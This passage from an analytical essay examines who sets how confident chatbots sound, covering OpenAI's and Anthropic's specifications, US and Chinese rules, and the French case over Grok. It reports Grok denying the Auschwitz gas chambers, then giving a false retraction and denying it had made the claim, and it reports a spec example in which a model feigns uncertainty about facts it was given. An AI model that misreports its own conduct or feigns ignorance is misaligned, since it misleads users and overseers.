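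In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) asks the model to mention uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. The model should be more explicit when an error could cause serious harm, which is close to the cost-of-error view. It should use everyday phrases such as "I think" and give percentages only if asked.

Excessive hedging also breaks the rule. In one of the Spec's examples, a user asks why one company wants to buy another. A model fails if it states a motive as fact or if it replies that it isn't sure and that everything is speculation. The approved answer describes the reports, suggests what the buyer "might" want, and adds that neither company has confirmed anything. A model could answer the question about the princes the same way.

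OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes. A confident right answer is best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. But a ranking doesn't include the distances between the outcomes, and these determine what a model should do. Take the invented scores used earlier for flat and hedged answers: 1, 0.6, 0, −1 and −3. At an 80% chance that Richard was guilty, the hedged answer came out ahead with an expected score of 0.28. Now change only the last score, from −3 to −1.2. The flat answer's expected score becomes

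$$0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 1.2 = 0.56$$

and the model should drop the hedge. Both sets of scores respect OpenAI's ranking. Someone who reads the Spec therefore can't work out how sure a claim must be before the model may state it flatly. That depends on the rewards in training, which OpenAI doesn't list there.

Every rule in the Spec has a level of authority, which determines who can override it and how. At the top are fixed rules, mostly about serious harm. None of the rules that bear most directly on confidence is among them:

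| Rule in the 2025 Spec | Level | What overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| Express uncertainty | Guideline | An instruction, or context alone |
| Assume an objective point of view | User | An explicit instruction from a deployer or user |
| Do not lie | User | An explicit instruction from OpenAI, a deployer or a user |
| Don't be sycophantic | User | An explicit instruction from a deployer or user |

The rule about uncertainty is the weakest of the four. A user's long history of asking for short, decisive answers could be enough to override it. Only an explicit instruction can override the rule against lying, which also requires the model to be forthright about its confidence. So when a user merely seems to dislike hedges, the uncertainty rule allows the model to leave out "probably", but the rule against lying arguably forbids it.

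OpenAI specifies how confident its model should sound when a user asks whether the model is conscious. A flat "yes" or a flat "no" breaks the rules, and the approved reply is "quite uncertain". OpenAI calls this a practical choice and believes it reflects the scientific consensus.

### The revision of October 2026

OpenAI replaced this text on 29 October 2026 because models increasingly need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version groups its guidance under five values: staying faithful to what people intend, doing as little harm as possible, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to decide for themselves, and acting with care. Honesty includes the model being truthful about its uncertainty, according to the summary in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model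 Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed guidance on style, and the model should now adapt its style to what people prefer. Objectivity remains a stronger default. Users and deployers can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one just because it guesses they would like it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules are still defaults that users and deployers can change.

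In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions of OpenAI's spec and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. Users can still explicitly override user-level rules, and context can still override guidelines. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

A difficult case for stated confidence is a user who likes brisk answers and asks who killed the Princes in the Tower. The model should drop "probably" from its answer if the word is a matter of style, but keep it if the word is a matter of honesty. It is better to treat it as a matter of honesty, because dropping it, unlike dropping a greeting or a bulleted list, changes what the reader believes about 1483.

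The new text gives users some ways to find out when a model has adapted to them. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes its section on context, which says the model should distinguish what a user said from what it inferred and shouldn't turn a single request into a lasting preference. Users should never have to wonder whether they would have received a better answer without personalization, and if they ask how the model used their past conversations, it should tell them fully and correctly. Cornelißen suggests testing this by asking the model why it personalized an answer. That is worth doing, but the model's explanation could be wrong too. Asking the original question again in an account without any history would be a better check.

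The Spec is also only a target, and OpenAI admitted with both versions that its models don't yet fully follow it. In March 2026 it released a set of test scenarios to measure how far they do. It says it usually writes the rules up to three months ahead of the models' behaviour, and it lists the calibrated expression of uncertainty among the behaviours that may need their own training methods.

### Anthropic's different target

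The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 is closer to the calibration view. Under it, Claude should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, and should follow the evidence and sound reasoning even where these conflict with the position of an official scientific or government body. A supporter of the deference view would object that when a model seems to find a mistake in the IPCC's report, the mistake is more likely to be the model's. OpenAI's 2025 text is closer to the deference view, and under it the model should give each significant view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it.

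On contested political topics, Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information and generally not to volunteer opinions, but it rules out false balance. Claude should hold back mainly where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, and speak plainly where the evidence is clear. The running cases seem to call for the same approach, with a flat statement about the Holocaust, a leaning with reasons on the princes, and no verdict on what counts as a first flight.

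Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution. Outsiders can more easily check whether a model follows rules. They can test whether it gave a percentage that nobody requested. Testing whether it conveyed exactly the confidence it has is much harder, because they would first need to measure that confidence. However, Anthropic's standard covers situations that no rule-writer thought of.

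### A line in the standing instructions

One instruction from a deployer, such as "Be concise and authoritative," can change how sure a chatbot sounds. The employee who writes it may be thinking about brand image, but the word "authoritative" can easily lead the model to hedge less. A museum's chatbot might then start stating guesses about the princes as facts, although nobody at the museum decided that it should.

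Other deployers deliberately change how confident the model sounds. In an example from OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, a company builds a chatbot called Fred on GPT-4 and instructs it to say that it doesn't know, or to deflect, if users ask about the underlying model. When a user asks, OpenAI's approved reply begins "I'm not sure", even though the instructions have just told the model the answer. OpenAI adds that using its models to mislead people may violate its usage policies, but it expects the model itself to comply with the company's instruction.

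Anthropic lets deployers have Claude decline to reveal which model a product uses, but Claude shouldn't deny being Claude, and should basically never lie. A chatbot that says "I'm not sure" when it knows the answer gives users false information about what it knows, whereas declining to answer only leaves them as uncertain as they were.

In a second example, a deployer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, the practice of favouring disadvantaged groups in hiring or admissions. When a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the approved reply is a flat "No", followed by an argument. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction and says it generally gives deployers broad latitude.

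The maker of a model is often also a deployer and can make such changes quickly. In May 2025, Grok repeatedly raised a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI announced that somebody had altered the chatbot's standing instructions without permission, and it began to publish them. By July they included a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if these were well substantiated. xAI removed that line within days, after Grok posted antisemitic messages. Because xAI published the instructions, outsiders could see the change, which they can't do with most deployers' instructions.

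OpenAI has promised that in its own products, including ChatGPT, it will never use its instructions to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity. The promise doesn't bind businesses that build on its models, and it doesn't cover accidents like the museum's.

### What users change when they ask

Users also affect how confident a model sounds, often by asking for a particular format. Someone who asks for a one-word answer leaves no room for a qualifier like "probably", even if they never mention confidence. The models that Ortu and colleagues tested departed from the scholarly account more often in social media posts and museum labels than in textbook chapters. A person who asks for a post probably doesn't expect the format to make the history worse.

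Users can change more by asking explicitly. In an example from the 2025 Model Spec, a frustrated user says, "I don't want to hear about both sides!" The approved reply explains that balance is the default, then agrees to frame things from the user's perspective for the rest of the conversation. This is harmless in an argument about taxes, but the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust is a factual question with no comparable second side to leave out, and the user's perspective on it may be false.

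The model handles that situation better in another of the Spec's examples. When a user insists that the Earth is flat, the model lets the user end the argument but keeps its answer, replying that the scientific consensus is otherwise but that it isn't there to persuade anyone.

### Why the company might deserve the decision

The company that trains a model can measure how well calibrated it is and retrain it. A museum that builds a chatbot on the model lacks the data and access to do this, and an individual user sees only a few answers, many of which they can't check. The company is also a single named organization that critics can hold to a published document.

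This argument is strongest where answer keys exist. On the fate of the princes, OpenAI has no record of right answers and no better access to the archives than anyone else. Its only expertise on such questions is knowing how its model performs on other hard ones. Companies also rarely show the evidence for the claim. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found that none of nine recent model releases reported calibration.

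The main objection is that over a billion people use chatbots, and a few companies make most of the models behind them. If a leading model is ten points too sure of Richard's guilt, everyone who asks it about him gets an answer with an error in the same direction.

OpenAI is aware of this kind of objection and says that if its models followed only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be making moral judgments on a very broad scale. It therefore lets people change most of its rules. But this helps only those who change them. Someone who has never thought about how confident a chatbot should sound gets the default, which a company has to choose.

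Companies also have a commercial interest in how confident their models sound, because people tend to like confident answers. OpenAI says it doesn't intend to optimize replies for revenue, or for time spent on its products that doesn't benefit users. Such intentions are only a partial safeguard, because rewarding a model for thumbs-up clicks could make it sound surer without anyone at the company wanting that.

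### Why the deployer might

A deployer knows what the answers are for, so it can set a higher confidence threshold for a court filing than for a quiz. It often knows its readers too. A school, for example, can ask its pupils what they understand by "probably".

A deployer knows its purpose, but that purpose can give it a reason to overstate the evidence. For example, a tour company selling tickets to a walk about the murder of the princes would probably sell more with "Richard III had them killed in this very tower" than with "the boys disappeared, and historians disagree about how."

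OpenAI relies partly on competition to restrain deployers, giving them wide latitude because it expects those who impose overly restrictive rules on users to lose business. This is plausible for a chatbot that refuses reasonable requests, since users notice a refusal at once and can go elsewhere. It is less plausible for overconfidence, which users often can't detect. Warren and colleagues found that trust fell after people learned of a mistake, but few tourists will ever learn that the guide's claim about 1483 was too strong, and competition could even favour the guide that sounds surer.

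OpenAI also points out that anyone can use ChatGPT itself, where stricter commitments apply. A tourist could check the guide's claim there, but would first need a reason to doubt it.

### Why the user might

The user acts on the answer and lives with the result. If a person prefers one clear sentence to a paragraph of qualifications, and understands what they give up, it is hard to see why a company should overrule them. People already decide how much risk to take on a doctor's or a mechanic's word. Users also have good reasons to want different levels of confidence. A novelist may need one culprit for a plot, while a doctoral student needs to know every doubt about Thomas More's account.

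But some requests go beyond what the evidence can support. No honest answer can satisfy "Tell me for certain who killed them." A model that complies makes the user feel certain but withholds the information they would need to decide whether they wanted that feeling. The new Model Spec, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, says that a model fails people if it optimizes for immediate approval, but undermines their agency if it privately decides what they "really" want. OpenAI wants the model to raise considerations the user may have missed, then leave the decision to them. For the princes, the model would say once that nobody knows for certain who killed them, then give its best guess.

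A user's choice can also affect other people. A pupil who asks for a paragraph without hedges may hand it to a teacher, and a journalist may print one. Their right to choose what they read doesn't give them the right to decide what their readers will believe.

### Style for the user, probability for nobody

The company's best claim concerns how often the answers are right, the deployer's concerns what they are for, and the user's concerns how they want to read them. This suggests a compromise in which users and deployers choose the style, and nobody may set the probability. If a model puts Richard's guilt at 80%, the compromise would sort some instructions as follows:

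| Instruction | Reply | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| User: "Keep it short." | "Probably Richard III." | Yes |
| User: "Give me a number." | "About 80% for Richard III." | Yes |
| User: "One name, your best guess." | "Richard III." | Yes |
| User: "Stop hedging." | "Richard III had them killed." | No |
| Deployer: "Sound authoritative." | "The evidence points to Richard III but doesn't prove his guilt." | Yes |
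| Deployer: "Always blame Henry VII." | "Henry VII had them killed." | Only in obvious fiction |

"Stop hedging" is the hardest of these. Without hedges or numbers, the model can only state a claim flatly or leave it out, and neither tells the reader that the claim is 80% likely. A request that sounds like a matter of style would therefore change how likely the reader thinks the claim is. The model can still mostly comply by writing "My best guess is Richard III" once and leaving out every later qualification. That may be all the user wanted, since five disclaimers are much more irritating than one.

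The one-name answer is honest because the user has just asked for a guess. If somebody pastes "Richard III" into an essay, readers can no longer tell that it was a guess, so a model that writes the essay itself should say that the answer is uncertain.

OpenAI's rules for preferences that a model infers come close to the compromise. Under both versions of the Spec, a hint about what someone would like to hear isn't enough to change the model's objective stance, but an explicit instruction can be. OpenAI defends this by saying that an explicit instruction keeps a change of factual stance transparent. That is a good defence when users give the instruction themselves. When a deployer gives it, the reader may not know that anything has changed, as OpenAI concedes about affirmative action. A notice on the screen, such as "This guide presents the case against Richard III", would restore most of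 the transparency and be little trouble for an honest deployer.

Somebody has to choose how to estimate the probability, so "nobody" can't be taken literally. Kim and Kang found that a different prompt can produce a very different figure for the same answer. Somebody also has to decide which historians count and how heavily training should penalize an error stated without hedging. The compromise can still forbid people to set the probability of a particular claim to get the answer they would like. A company could choose its method before seeing which accounts of the past the method favours, publish it, and apply it to every question alike.

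OpenAI's rule about consciousness would fail that test, because the company directly set the confidence level for that one question. Its stated reason, that uncertainty reflects the scientific consensus, may well be right. But OpenAI has an interest in how its product answers when people ask whether it is conscious, and an outsider can't tell how much that interest affected the choice.

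## Governments, courts and the public as deciders

A company can promise to keep its interests out of its model's answers, but outsiders can't hold it to that promise without some power over it. Governments can withhold contracts and impose fines, and courts can award damages. These powers could force a company to fix a chatbot that casts doubt on a well-documented massacre, but a government whose soldiers carried out the massacre could use the same powers to make the chatbot sound unsure that it happened.

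### What American agencies ask of vendors

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order that allows federal agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to "prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

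The truth-seeking clause is a decent short rule for questions about history. Under it, a model should state the Holocaust's death toll without hedging and express some doubt about what happened to the Princes in the Tower. But the clause doesn't specify how much doubt, since a model acknowledges uncertainty whether it puts the probability of Richard III's guilt at 55% or 95%.

The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), issued in December, explains how to apply the order. Every vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, a document describing the model and its test results, instructions for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. An agency can also ask what standing instructions govern the model's replies when reliable information is "incomplete, contradictory, or subject to individual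 interpretation". The last category would cover the dispute over the first aeroplane flight. The agency can request test scores on ambiguous and straightforward questions, and details of any changes the vendor made to comply with foreign regulations.

A vendor may therefore have to disclose what it told the model to do about uncertainty, but the guidance doesn't set a score the model must reach. The guidance also doesn't mention calibration, so model reports that leave calibration out, as recent ones have, would apparently still meet the minimum requirement. An agency could learn more by asking what percentage of the answers a model gives at 90% confidence are right.

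If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, however, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor the cost of removing the model. Agencies had until March 2026 to change their purchasing rules, and the Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions to its buyers in May. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. It exempts national security systems and therefore much of the work of the intelligence agencies, which already have detailed rules for wording uncertainty.

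The Brennan Center (2025), a legal research institute, objected that the order would promote censorship and make AI less reliable, because contracts would depend on an agency's own definition of "truth-seeking". The order's opening section gives this worry some support, since it describes "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as a destructive ideology and counts incorporating concepts like systemic racism as part of it. Suppose a civil servant asks a model why black families in 1930s Chicago struggled to get federally insured mortgages. An accurate answer has to describe official discrimination, which a historian might well call systemic. A vendor afraid of losing its contract could make its model hedge that answer even though the evidence is strong.

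The budget office's guidance seems less risky in this respect because it restates the neutrality principle without the order's words "such as DEI". The order also says the government should hesitate to regulate models sold privately. But a company that adjusts its main model to keep a federal contract also changes the answers its other customers get.

### Official history in China

The Chinese government much more directly regulates what chatbots tell the public. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that damages the country's image or undermines national unity. They also require providers to improve the accuracy of their models' output. These aims conflict when an accurate account of an event would embarrass the state.

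In 2024 a Chinese standards committee issued a technical standard that sets numerical targets for when a model should decline to answer. Providers must keep two lists of at least 500 questions each, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first list and no more than 5% of the second. The second list must include questions about China's political system, history and revolutionary martyrs, and the model's answers to them must be acceptable. A provider therefore can't comply simply by making its chatbot refuse to discuss politics.

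In January 2025, The Guardian tried the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek. The chatbot declined to discuss the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, and it stated the Chinese government's position on Taiwan as plain fact. Neither reply reflected the evidence, since the killings are well documented and the claim about Taiwan is disputed.

Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu tested this more systematically in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), with 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model refused 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while the American models they tested refused fewer than 3%. Refusal rates alone can't show how much of this is due to regulation and how much to training on text that censors had already filtered, but in either case a user whose question about 1989 is refused doesn't learn what happened.

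Chinese courts also punish people who doubt official figures. In 2021 a court in Nanjing jailed the blogger Qiu Ziming for eight months after he suggested that more Chinese soldiers had died in a border clash with India than the official count of four. A chatbot provider in China therefore has a strong reason to make its model state the official figure without hedging.

### Grok and the Holocaust

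In many European countries, doubting the Holocaust can be a crime. In *Elon Musk's Grok goes viral for reviving a long-debunked claim about Auschwitz*, Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025) count at least 14 EU countries that specifically outlaw Holocaust denial. French prosecutors are now applying such a law to a chatbot.

In the first incident, in May 2025, a user asked Grok how many Jews the Nazis had killed. Grok gave the correct figure of six million, then added that it was "sceptical of these figures" because people might have manipulated them for political ends. It also called the scale of the tragedy "undeniable", as The Independent reported. A test that checked only the number would have passed this answer, even though Grok expressed too little confidence in the number.

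The usual explanation is the unauthorized change to Grok's standing instructions on 14 May that led to its remarks about "white genocide". But much of the evidence for this is Grok's own output, which cited a "programming error" and a rogue employee. A letter to xAI published by Senator Hickenlooper's office (2025) attributes the explanation to the company, whereas The Decoder (2025) reported on 19 May that xAI had not confirmed any link. The explanation is plausible, but a chatbot's account of its own mistake is weak evidence, because the chatbot may have no access to records of what its makers changed.

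In the second and worse incident, on 17 November 2025, a user asked Grok about the gas chambers at Auschwitz in a thread under a post by a convicted French Holocaust denier. Grok claimed in French, without any hedge, that the plans of the crematoria showed facilities "designed for disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus" and that the traces of cyanide there were too small for repeated gassings. *Contestation de crime contre l'humanité et négationnisme sur le réseau social X* (2025), a statement by the French rights groups LDH and SOS Racisme, quotes the reply at length.

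Like much Holocaust denial, the reply drew a false conclusion from a fact. The camp's staff did use Zyklon B, a pesticide, to disinfect clothes and living quarters. They also used it to murder people in gas chambers built for that purpose. The Auschwitz Memorial told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that building plans show undressing rooms, openings for the poison and lifts for corpses. The SS listed every disinfection room in the camp complex in July 1943, and the gas chambers are not on the list.

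The next day, replying in German to someone else, Grok called the claim false and stated that the post had been deleted immediately. *French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'* reports that the post was still online on the evening of 19 November, after a million views. In other replies, Grok denied making the claim. The retraction itself included a confident falsehood, and probably few people who saw the original post saw the correction.

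French law forbids people to contest the reality or genocidal nature of Nazi crimes, according to Newser's *France Has Beef With Musk's Grok Over Auschwitz Posts*. The main provision is the Gayssot Act of 1990. In 1997, France's highest criminal court ruled that grossly understating the number of victims in bad faith counts as contesting the crimes. An expression of doubt like the one in May could therefore also raise a legal question, though a court would have to decide whose bad faith was involved.

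LDH and SOS Racisme filed a criminal complaint, and prosecutors added the November post to an investigation of X, the social network on which Grok operates. That investigation had begun in January 2025 over suspected manipulation of X's algorithm. Police searched X's Paris offices in February 2026, and prosecutors summoned Elon Musk for a voluntary interview (Hendrix, 2026, *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X*). Musk did not attend the interview on 20 April (Turki, 2026, *Elon Musk skips probe as France investigates X*).

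On 6 May 2026 the Paris prosecutor's office (2026) opened a judicial investigation into nine sets of suspected offences. Most concern personal data or sexual images, and the last is denial of a crime against humanity, "facilitated" by Grok. The prosecutor asked the judges to place Musk, the former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, a stage that comes before any trial. The judges could do this by summons or, failing that, by warrant, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). No verdict had followed by early December 2026. Musk calls the case politically motivated, and X has accused the prosecutors of bending French law to restrict free speech.

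The word "facilitated" leaves open whether anyone intended the denial. The Gayssot Act was written for people who can intend to deny a crime, and nobody at xAI seems to have typed the sentence about disinfection. The judges could look for intent in the company's decisions about training and moderation, or decide that the law doesn't apply. If they hold xAI responsible, the company will have a strong reason to test how Grok answers questions about the Holocaust, in every language and after every change to its instructions.

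Enforcement across borders is another obstacle. The US Justice Department told French authorities that it would not help them investigate X, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Newswav. The European Union can also act under its Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to limit the risks they create. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) asks what regulators can achieve on more contested content if they can't enforce the Act over the sexual images of children that Grok produced. Her doubt seems justified, because regulators can identify such an image far more easily than an answer that sounds ten percentage points too confident that Richard III had his nephews killed.

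### What a disclaimer is worth in court

American law generally lets people deny the Holocaust, but a living person can sue over a false statement that damages their reputation. Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely described him as an embezzler. In May 2023 a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit by a gun-rights group. It correctly summarized passages he pasted in. When he gave it a link to the full complaint, it first replied that it couldn't open links, then described a complaint accusing Walters of stealing from the group. Walters had no part in the case. Riehl found within about an hour and a half that the story was false, and he never published it.

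In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), the judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, that Walters hadn't shown OpenAI was at fault, and that he had no damages to recover. The disclaimers helped OpenAI on the first two points. OpenAI's terms warned users that answers could be wrong, and Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT's answers were sometimes made up. But he had also received a much more specific warning, a reply from ChatGPT stating that it couldn't open the document it went on to describe.

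The ruling therefore doesn't establish that small print excuses every false answer. OpenAI would have a harder case to defend if the reader had never used ChatGPT, got no specific warning and repeated the story to Walters's employer.

A Canadian tribunal gave a company's warnings less weight in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. Another page on the airline's website gave the correct rule, and Air Canada argued that he could have checked it. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another wasn't, and awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars. Unlike Riehl, who had doubted the answer he got and checked it, Moffatt had relied on his and lost money.

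German law may be even stricter. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI after Grok falsely stated that taxpayers' money financed the campaign group Campact. The court treated the statement as xAI's own, even though a program had generated it.

If courts did accept general disclaimers as a complete defence, companies would have little reason to hedge the answers that need it. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 80 have a 99% chance of being right and 20 have a 54% chance. On average, the answers have a 90% chance of being right:

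$$0.8 \times 0.99 + 0.2 \times 0.54 = 0.90$$

Readers who see a notice that the chatbot "can make mistakes" learn at most that about one answer in ten is wrong. The notice appears with all 100 answers, so it can't help them find the 20 doubtful ones. A court that wanted to encourage useful hedges would give much more weight to a warning attached to a specific claim than to one at the bottom of the screen.

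Strict liability for every falsehood would lead a company to hedge as much as it could, even on settled questions, because it would pay for wrong answers but earn nothing extra for clear ones.

Defamation law also doesn't cover most claims about history. English and American law generally don't let anyone sue for defamation of the dead, so a chatbot can call Richard III a murderer without legal risk. A family accused of betraying its neighbours during a war could sue only if the statement damaged its living members.

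### Certificates and independent tests

In *Truthful AI* (2021), Owain Evans and colleagues proposed that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that carry an unacceptably high risk of being false when the system could feasibly have recognized this. The standard doesn't require anyone to prove that a machine intended to deceive. They also proposed institutions to apply it, some to test and certify systems before release and others to judge complaints about particular statements afterwards.

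The November post about Auschwitz would clearly count as a negligent falsehood, since the evidence against it is overwhelming and easy to find. The May reply is a less clear case, because its figure was correct and "I am sceptical" describes an attitude. To catch it, a certifier would have to examine the confidence a reply conveys as well as the facts it states. The standard would rule out the flat claim about the princes, "Richard III had them killed", only if the certifier considered a one-in-five chance of error unacceptable. The proposal therefore needs someone to set a confidence threshold.

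Evans and colleagues themselves worried that political interests could capture such bodies and use them for censorship or propaganda. No government has set up a general truth certifier of this kind, but outside groups without legal powers have begun to do the testing.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, published one such test in 2026, titled *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Its staff put the same 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and graded the answers by hand on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Transparency included communicating uncertainty, but also citing good sources, admitting limits and separating fact from opinion.

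The chatbots answered many questions accurately, and none repeated the main false claim behind the more sensitive topics. Some presented outdated information as current. Several gave a single answer to questions on which the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. This last fault is partly one of overconfidence, because a chatbot that states an England-only rule without qualification to someone in Scotland sounds far surer than it should, even though the rule may be certain in England.

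Asking every day was a good choice, because a user who asks once can't tell that the answer would have changed by the next morning. Daily asking also resembles the method of estimating a model's internal confidence by repeating a question. If a chatbot answers a question one way on 40 days and another way on 30, and uses no hedge on any of them, its wording is unfaithful. Full Fact could use its records to check for this directly. The records would be much less useful for measuring calibration, because ten weeks of answers to 22 questions test knowledge of only 22 things.

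The questions mostly concern current public affairs in Britain, such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers, so the scores are weak evidence of how chatbots handle other subjects, such as fifteenth-century history. Full Fact also wrote the benchmark answers itself. It published them with the questions, so anyone who disagrees can point to a particular line, which chatbot makers rarely make possible with their own training data.

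### Asking the public

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, asked about 1,000 Americans in 2023 what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. The organizers turned the widely supported statements into a set of principles and trained an experimental model on it. About half of the ideas in it overlapped with Anthropic's existing rules. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality, and one of its principles favoured balanced information that reflects all sides of a situation.

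The experimental model was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's rules and showed less social bias. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it added one of the public's principles, about being accessible to people with disabilities, but did not adopt the full set.

OpenAI ran a similar exercise in 2025, in which more than 1,000 people from several countries ranked possible answers to questions about values. OpenAI compared their preferences with its Model Spec and found that the two mostly agreed. It changed the text in some places where they didn't, and declined or postponed other changes. Both exercises were consultations rather than votes, because the company running each one chose the questions and decided what to do with the results.

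Neither exercise seems to have asked how sure a chatbot should sound about a disputed event. That question would need careful wording, because people who vote for balance in general may not want false balance about the Holocaust death toll.

A random group of citizens is well placed to decide how much worse a false accusation is than a missing answer, a judgment that the cost-of-error view requires but can't provide. A panel could hear from a family accused of wartime betrayal and from the descendants of the people betrayed, then recommend how sure a chatbot should be before it names anyone. The company would still have to estimate the probability that an accusation is true, because the citizens would have no particular insight into a question like who killed the Princes in the Tower, and their majority vote on it would be worthless as evidence.

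### When a legislature decides what happened

The best argument for giving governments a role is that voters can remove them, whereas a chatbot's users can't vote out its maker. Other people affected by the chatbot's answers, such as the descendants of a massacre's victims, may never have agreed to its terms of service. LDH and SOS Racisme make a version of this argument when they call for "strict and democratic" regulation of AI.

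Elected legislatures have misused this authority, though. In 2018 Poland's parliament made it a crime, punishable by up to three years in prison, to blame the Polish nation for Nazi crimes "contrary to the facts". It removed the criminal penalties within months, after protests from Israel and the United States. Even with the words "contrary to the facts", the original law could have discouraged accurate answers. In 1941, for example, Polish residents of Jedwabne murdered hundreds of their Jewish neighbours. A company operating a chatbot under that law would have had a reason to make its model vague about the massacre, even if a court would eventually have accepted the truth as a defence.

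The French law on Holocaust denial and the sentence against Qiu Ziming are also alike in punishing people for doubting a number that the state accepts, so defenders of the French law need to explain the difference. One answer is that the French law protects a finding others have tested, since historians in many countries arrived at about six million without needing permission from the French government. Independent researchers couldn't check the Chinese casualty figure in the same way, and a state that forbids such checks is protecting itself.

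In 2012, France's Constitutional Council struck down a law against denying genocides that parliament itself had recognized, because the legislature would have been deciding what happened and then punishing disagreement. In 2016, it upheld the Gayssot Act, which bans denying crimes that a court had established after hearing evidence. This distinction would be useful for chatbots too. A government could require models to report well-established findings accurately, but it shouldn't decide what those findings are.

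Even then, a legal duty to be accurate works only for extreme errors that can be proved in court, such as Grok's false claims about the gas chambers. Prosecutors couldn't prove that a model should put Richard's guilt at 80% instead of 65%. If the law covered such estimates, whichever official brought the case would decide the number.

### Experts and the people who pay them

Governments can avoid some of these problems by leaving the judgment to specialists, but they may keep some control over the wording. Scientists write the IPCC's reports, for example, and government representatives then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Their approval gives the summary authority that a purely scientific document would lack, but the process also lets oil-exporting countries ask for weaker wording.

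A body that certified chatbots would also face pressure from the companies, because it would need their technical staff to explain how the models work and possibly their money to pay for tests. Full Fact argues that AI companies shouldn't assess themselves, and has itself received substantial funding from Google and Meta in the past. That funding doesn't make its grades biased, but an outsider would reasonably want to know about it. A levy on all large developers, paid to a body that no single developer can defund, would reduce the problem.

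Published methods offer more protection than the reputation of the people involved. If a certifier releases its questions, answers and grading rules, as Full Fact did, a historian who thinks an answer is wrong can challenge it. But developers can also train their models on the published questions and score well on those alone. Keeping some questions secret until the next round, then releasing them, would allow both outside criticism and a fair test.

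### One standard or several

Some defenders of competition would rather have no common standard. If five chatbots differ about Richard III, their disagreement warns users that the question is open, and a mistake by one company doesn't mislead everybody. How much this helps depends on whether the chatbots make different mistakes. Suppose each of $k$ systems is typically off by $\sigma$ points, and the correlation between any two systems' errors is $\rho$. A reader who averages their answers will then typically be off by

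$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}}$$

If five chatbots are each typically off by 10 points, their average is typically off by about 4.5 points when their errors are unrelated. When their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average is off by about 9.2 points, hardly better than one chatbot. These figures are invented, but models from different companies learn from much of the same text, and Röttger and colleagues found that they lean the same way on political topics. Competition between companies therefore probably protects readers less than the number of products suggests.

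Competition between countries creates a less useful kind of variety. A company that followed every local law could offer a chatbot that described an event as fact in one country, hedged about it in another and refused to discuss it in a third. Users would have no way of knowing that legislation caused the difference. The American guidance already lets agencies ask vendors what they have changed to satisfy foreign governments. Ordinary users could get similar information from a notice beside the answer, such as "Local law restricts what this service can tell you about this event."

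A common standard is easier to defend if it covers methods rather than answers. Regulators in different countries could require the same calibration tests on questions with known answers, the same checks for differences between languages, and a public record of changes to standing instructions. Companies could still assign different probabilities to Richard's guilt, and no government would have to take a position on it. Such a standard would probably have exposed the altered instructions behind Grok's replies about South Africa sooner.
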